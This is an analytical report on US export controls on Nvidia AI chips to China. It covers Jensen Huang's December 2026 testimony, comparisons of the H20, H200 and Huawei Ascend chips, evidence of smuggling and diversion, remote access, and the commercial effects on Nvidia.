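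Huang dropped that claim in December 2026. On 1 December, two House committees questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a hostile summary by the Republican majority, reports that he no longer denied smuggling but would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks. Two days later he went further in public, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed a long supply chain in which other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers and sell them on. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he still said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China.

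Huang also retreated on the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips. In July 2025 he told a television audience not to worry about it. According to the House committee, he has since said that he was not aware the Chinese military used the chips, was unfamiliar with the military uses of his technology, and would defer to the government on them. If he was that unfamiliar with the subject, he had little basis for reassuring the audience.

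His position on sales changed less. In his remarks for the House, he still defended licensed sales to China and included the warning about Huawei and 5G. The *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), submitted to the Senate, is more cautious. In it, Huang still held that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, but he neither asked for permission to sell to China nor criticised the controls. He wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. He had defended the sales only two days earlier, so he was probably adapting to a hostile audience more than changing his mind.

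The Senate statement also includes the principle that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. The GAIN AI Act, which Huang had lobbied against a year earlier, had a similar aim, though a company can accept that principle and still oppose a law that enforces it. Van Hollen asked why Nvidia had supplied Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling inquiry, when American companies were clamouring for the same chips. Huang answered that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. His answer supports Turpin's point that Nvidia has more willing buyers than chips, and suggests that Nvidia gives up some American sales to keep its position abroad.

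Huang came closest to conceding a point to Turpin near the end of the statement, where he wrote that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". Since at least August 2025, Turpin had been treating the company as a national asset in a cold war. But Huang was writing about how China and others might obtain restricted technology. He promised better security and compliance but did not say that Nvidia should sell less to China.

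## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

### The H20 and Chinese AI progress

Trump called the H20 obsolete, while the former officials who wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 said it beat the banned H100 at inference. The H20 does arithmetic slowly but moves data fast, so each side could cite a real figure. The table compares it with the H100, the H200 and the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, using the makers' published specifications. The last two columns are calculations.

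| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak speed (trillion 16-bit operations/s) | Inference limit for one user (fragments/s) | Training time on 10,000 chips (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 | 4.0 | 148 | 57 | 123 |
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 989 | 48 | 18 |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 989 | 69 | 18 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 | 3.2 | 752 | 46 | 24 |

The inference column uses the same 70-gigabyte model as the earlier example. The H20 moves 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can give one user at most 57 fragments a second (4,000 ÷ 70). For training, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every fragment of training text. Training the model on 15 trillion fragments therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would finish in 18 days and 10,000 H20s in four months.

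In its 2025 paper *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted to stop the sales, puts the H20 ahead of the H100 by 20% at inference, which almost exactly matches its advantage in bandwidth. The lead shrinks, and can reverse, when an operator serves many users at once.

Huawei's 910C looks better overall than the H20 on paper but performs worse in use. The Institute for Progress puts it at about 60% of the H100's inference performance, far below what its bandwidth would allow. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, said on ChinaTalk's August 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY POD* that Huawei's chips overheat and their software is not yet good. He thought the number of chips mattered more than their quality. Lutnick had put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, and Nvidia might have sold China a million H20s.

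China already had about a million H20s by April 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated, and Chinese technology companies had ordered 1.3 million more for about $16 billion. The institute called this order more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI computing cluster. That is true by number of chips, but 1.3 million H20s have the processing speed of about 195,000 H100s, so for training the order was roughly equivalent to one Colossus.

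The July 2025 reversal seems to have put very few H20s into China. NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped shipments. At the order's implied price of about $12,000 each, that is about 370,000 chips. Sales in the quarter ending in October 2025 were $50 million, which would be about 4,000 chips at the same price. In its forecast for early 2026, NVIDIA assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

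The H200 sales of 2026 probably mattered more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would be about 80,000 H200s, which would match about half a million H20s for training. The count is uncertain, since a few days before Nvidia disclosed its sales, Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China.

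It is harder to establish whether all this sped up Chinese AI, because nobody can observe the models Chinese developers would have built without the chips. The Institute for Progress says Tencent may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. Pottinger and Tobin credited H20s with DeepSeek's success, but DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it trained its V3 model on H800s, an earlier chip for China with the H100's processing speed. DeepSeek's rise is therefore better evidence about the effect of the H800 than about that of the H20.

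Chinese progress has other explanations too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of it rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Chinese developers can extract these by training their own models on the American models' answers. Kyle Chan, in testimony to another House committee, blamed the Chinese labs' shortage of computing power on limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Money may now be less of a constraint. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, who runs The Information's Asia bureau, says DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot have more money than computing power to spend it on. More chips would probably speed up progress for those two companies at least.

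### Dependence and self-sufficiency

Huawei was designing strong AI chips before the US imposed the controls that Huang blames for China's drive to make its own. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei designed the world's most powerful AI chip, on paper, in 2019, three years before the first US controls on such chips.

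An earlier American measure did push Huawei towards Chinese factories. TSMC had made the 2019 chip, and Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei didn't make another AI chip until 2024, and that chip was substantially worse. The cutoff therefore also set Huawei back by years. Selling Nvidia chips to other Chinese companies would not have restored Huawei's access to TSMC.

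Beijing also does not seem to want the dependence on American chips that Lutnick and Huang hoped for. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China in April that, according to Lutnick, China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn described a policy of favouring domestic suppliers even if this led to shortages. The large H200 deliveries that autumn suggest that Chinese companies will still buy American chips when Beijing lets them. Heim said in 2025 that these companies were also buying Huawei's Ascend chips as a hedge, because they did not know when Washington would cut them off. If so, American sales alone did not stop them from buying from Huawei, and Washington's changes in policy gave them another reason to do so.

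Huawei is still a long way from replacing Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's new Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the processing speed of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, and half that of the H100. Huawei's total output of computing power is therefore about 1/25 of Nvidia's. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, gave Congress a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, 1% to 2% of American output.

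Even these figures may overstate China's own chip manufacturing. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from Taiwan's TSMC. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that by March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, which contain two dies each, and 600,000 of its single-die 910B chips. Those chips contain about 2.4 million dies in total, so the dies from TSMC could account for much of what Huawei has sold.

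Cottier and Bye, also at Epoch AI, used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They measured the cooling equipment on each building to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then inferred which chips were installed from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the site has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The uncertainty is large, from 36,000 to 141,000, because nobody outside can see which chips are in the buildings. The estimate also covers only one site, not China's total computing power, though the researchers found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or exceed it.

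Inference is where Chinese chips have advanced most. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that at the start of December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), in China's official science and technology newspaper 科技日报, gives DeepSeek's measurements from live traffic. With requests averaging 98,400 tokens (fragments of text), the system typically began its answer in 277 milliseconds and then produced 138 tokens a second for each user. DeepSeek reused earlier calculations for 97% of the input, so a good deal of this speed comes from software. It did not publish some of the components that a complete service needs.

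This supports part of Huang's argument. A leading Chinese developer has done the tedious work of adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and others can now copy that work. But DeepSeek made the measurements itself, and they cover only inference. Zhong Xinlong, a Chinese researcher whom the newspaper interviewed, expects the shift to free the most powerful chips for developing new models. If he is right, China can use Ascends to serve customers and Nvidia chips to train models, and buying more of one does not mean buying fewer of the other.

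The controls' effect on the American lead in computing power depends heavily on whether they make Chinese factories expand faster. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a set of scenarios from a research firm, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. If Washington strictly enforces limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, the American lead in 2030 would be 17 to 1 if China's chip production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows fast. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the lead would be 5 to 1 with slow growth and 3 to 1 with fast growth.

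On these numbers, Huang's argument could favour looser rules only if strict controls caused the fast growth in China's factories and looser rules prevented it. Even then, both policies would lead to the same ratio, 5 to 1. If China expands its factories at the same pace under either policy, strict controls leave the United States further ahead.

### The cost to American companies

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge because of the H20 requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. But its revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier. For the year to January 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $215.9 billion, up from $130.5 billion. That increase of $85 billion was five times the roughly $17 billion it had billed customers in China and Hong Kong the year before.

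Nvidia's growth continued without China. In the quarter to July 2026 its revenue more than doubled to $96.2 billion, and it forecast $108 billion for the next quarter without counting on any Chinese data-centre computing revenue. It then sold $2.4 billion of H200-type chips there, equal to about 2% of the forecast. These figures don't rule out a loss, since Nvidia might have grown faster with China open.

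Huang has said that the controls cut Nvidia's market share in China from 95% to 50%, and later to zero. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, objected that Nvidia had never published the numbers behind the first two percentages. The market may also have shrunk when Nvidia's chips left it, in which case Huawei could gain a large share without selling many more chips. The figure of zero was out of date by the autumn of 2026, when Nvidia was again making sales in China.

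Huang says the greater danger is that Huawei will take foreign markets from American suppliers. McGuire thinks this is unlikely as long as Huawei cannot make enough chips for China itself. He also rejects comparisons with industries such as solar panels, where China faced weak competitors, because Nvidia and TSMC are expanding with huge amounts of capital. His argument is stronger for the next few years than for the 2030s, when China may have better chipmaking machines.

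Critics of the sales also claim that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers. The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that, because of the chip shortage, each H20 order used factory capacity that could have made better chips for Americans. Nvidia denied this in September 2025, saying that H20 sales had no effect on its ability to supply other products.

Nvidia was right that selling the H20s already in its warehouse would not delay deliveries to American customers. Americans had little use for those chips, although Nvidia did sell about $650 million worth to a customer outside China. Making new H20s is different because, like Nvidia's other AI chips, they need advanced memory and TSMC's factories. The 1.3 million H20s on order in early 2025 equalled about a quarter of the five million chips Huang expected Nvidia to make that year, though a Blackwell chip uses about twice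 as much silicon as an H20. An order that size could well have delayed deliveries to Americans. The H200 sales of 2026 were too small a part of Nvidia's business to delay them much.

The sales may also hurt American AI developers. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already use Chinese models widely because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Chips that improve those models add to Nvidia's revenue but hurt some of its American customers, who compete with the Chinese developers.

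### The Chinese military and smuggling

Chinese institutions with military links have bought restricted Nvidia chips. The best evidence is their own purchasing records, which Reuters found and *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips* (Tian, 2026) summarises. Northwestern Polytechnical University, on the US export blacklist since 2001 over alleged missile proliferation, recorded buying two H200s in October 2026. Its cybersecurity school had signed a contract in January for access to two servers with eight H200s each. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which Washington blacklisted in 2020, described a server with eight older A100 chips in a July 2025 purchasing notice.

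The H200 licences exclude military users, so a licence naming an approved buyer evidently does not determine where every chip goes. But the numbers are tiny, and a purchasing record does not show whether a university used the chips for weapons research or ordinary teaching. Tian's opinion piece calls it "beyond dispute" that the Chinese military has recorded such purchases, which is too strong because the records come from universities that also do civilian work.

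Smuggling on a much larger scale is now hard to doubt. Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 that The Information had interviewed participants in eight networks that smuggled H100s. American prosecutors allege that smugglers sent at least $510 million of servers to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. They say the smugglers fooled inspectors with dummy machines and used a hair dryer to move the serial-number labels. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) count seventeen defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration. The government still has to prove these charges against each defendant who contests them.

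The Megaspeed case is less certain than the headlines about Huang suggest. The Departments of Commerce and Justice confirm that Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and that American and Singaporean officials inspected it that month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but both departments refer only to conduct that "may have occurred". Rhodium Group reports that Commerce put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on its export blacklist on 23 November 2026. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and its former chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen), over possible false declarations about server purchases. Its government says the inquiry into her is not about espionage, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026).

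Grunewald compiles the numbers from press reports. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia failed to find about 50,000 of them in a late 2025 audit. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, and Jensen Huang says the company counted every one. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth $7.5 billion, into China. Nobody has established how many of these were among the chips Megaspeed bought, and no court has tested the claim.

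The highest estimate of diversion comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research company that sells its data to subscribers. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) say that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. The number of chips would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling and the rest of the server.

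*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published in December, presents some of the evidence. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it is shipped next. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. SemiAnalysis relies instead on price. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

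That is good evidence that many are AI servers, but it supports a total far below 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis puts the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. The rest of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate depends on earlier years and on private data that outsiders cannot check.

### Remote access

Until a new rule in November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally, so they did not need to smuggle chips to use them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this remote access at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the estimate for Horinger. It also gives a forecast, made before the rule, of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips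 together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is roughly right, counting only licensed H20 and H200 sales badly understates how much Chinese developers rely on Nvidia.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could together leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind their competitors. Some banned chips may also be available to rent inside China. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot renting Nvidia servers there from a drone distributor, which had acquired them through a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.
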